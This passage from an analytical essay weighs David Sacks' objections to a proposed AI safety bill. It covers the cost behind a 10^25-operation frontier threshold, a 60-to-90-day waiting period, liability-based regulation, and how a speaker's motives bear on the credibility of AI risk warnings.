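Sacks made his most specific objection in October, to a bill he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft would count a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Sacks thought some of the ideas were reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

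Rough arithmetic supports him. A good Nvidia chip from 2022 can manage about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so it would take about seven million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could raise. A fixed threshold also covers more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold regularly or adding a test based on revenue. Anthropic's response to such a change would be good evidence of its motives.

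The 60-to-90-day wait is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would most hurt the companies whose models can already help build their successors, including Anthropic. A competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up. The wait could still suit Anthropic if it stopped OpenAI or Google from pulling ahead, but that would be a pause in competition among the leading companies rather than a barrier to newcomers.

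Liability, which Sacks prefers, would spare startups the cost of approvals and may work well for ordinary accidents. It works badly for the largest ones, because a court cannot make a company pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore cannot fully deter a disaster whose damages would exceed the company's assets, and no one could sue after an extinction.

The companies had achieved little regulatory capture by September, whatever their intentions. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) says their warnings ran into "political intransigence" in Washington. That failure doesn't prove their motives were good, since attempts at capture can fail.

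### Self-serving and true

Even a proven motive would not settle whether AI is dangerous. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but its advertisements may still be accurate about how fires start. The same applies to critics such as Sacks, an investor who could gain from light regulation of startups. His financial interest does not make the arithmetic on the threshold any less sound.

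Motive affects how much weight a warning deserves. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. If chief executives would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it gives the reader no reason to change that estimate. Now suppose a researcher in Coxon's position is twice as likely to resign in alarm if the danger is real as if it is not. His resignation should then raise the estimate to about 9.5 percent. Coxon's warning counts for more because he gave up money to make it. Amodei could add similar weight to his own by having Anthropic observe the 60-to-90-day wait before any law required it.
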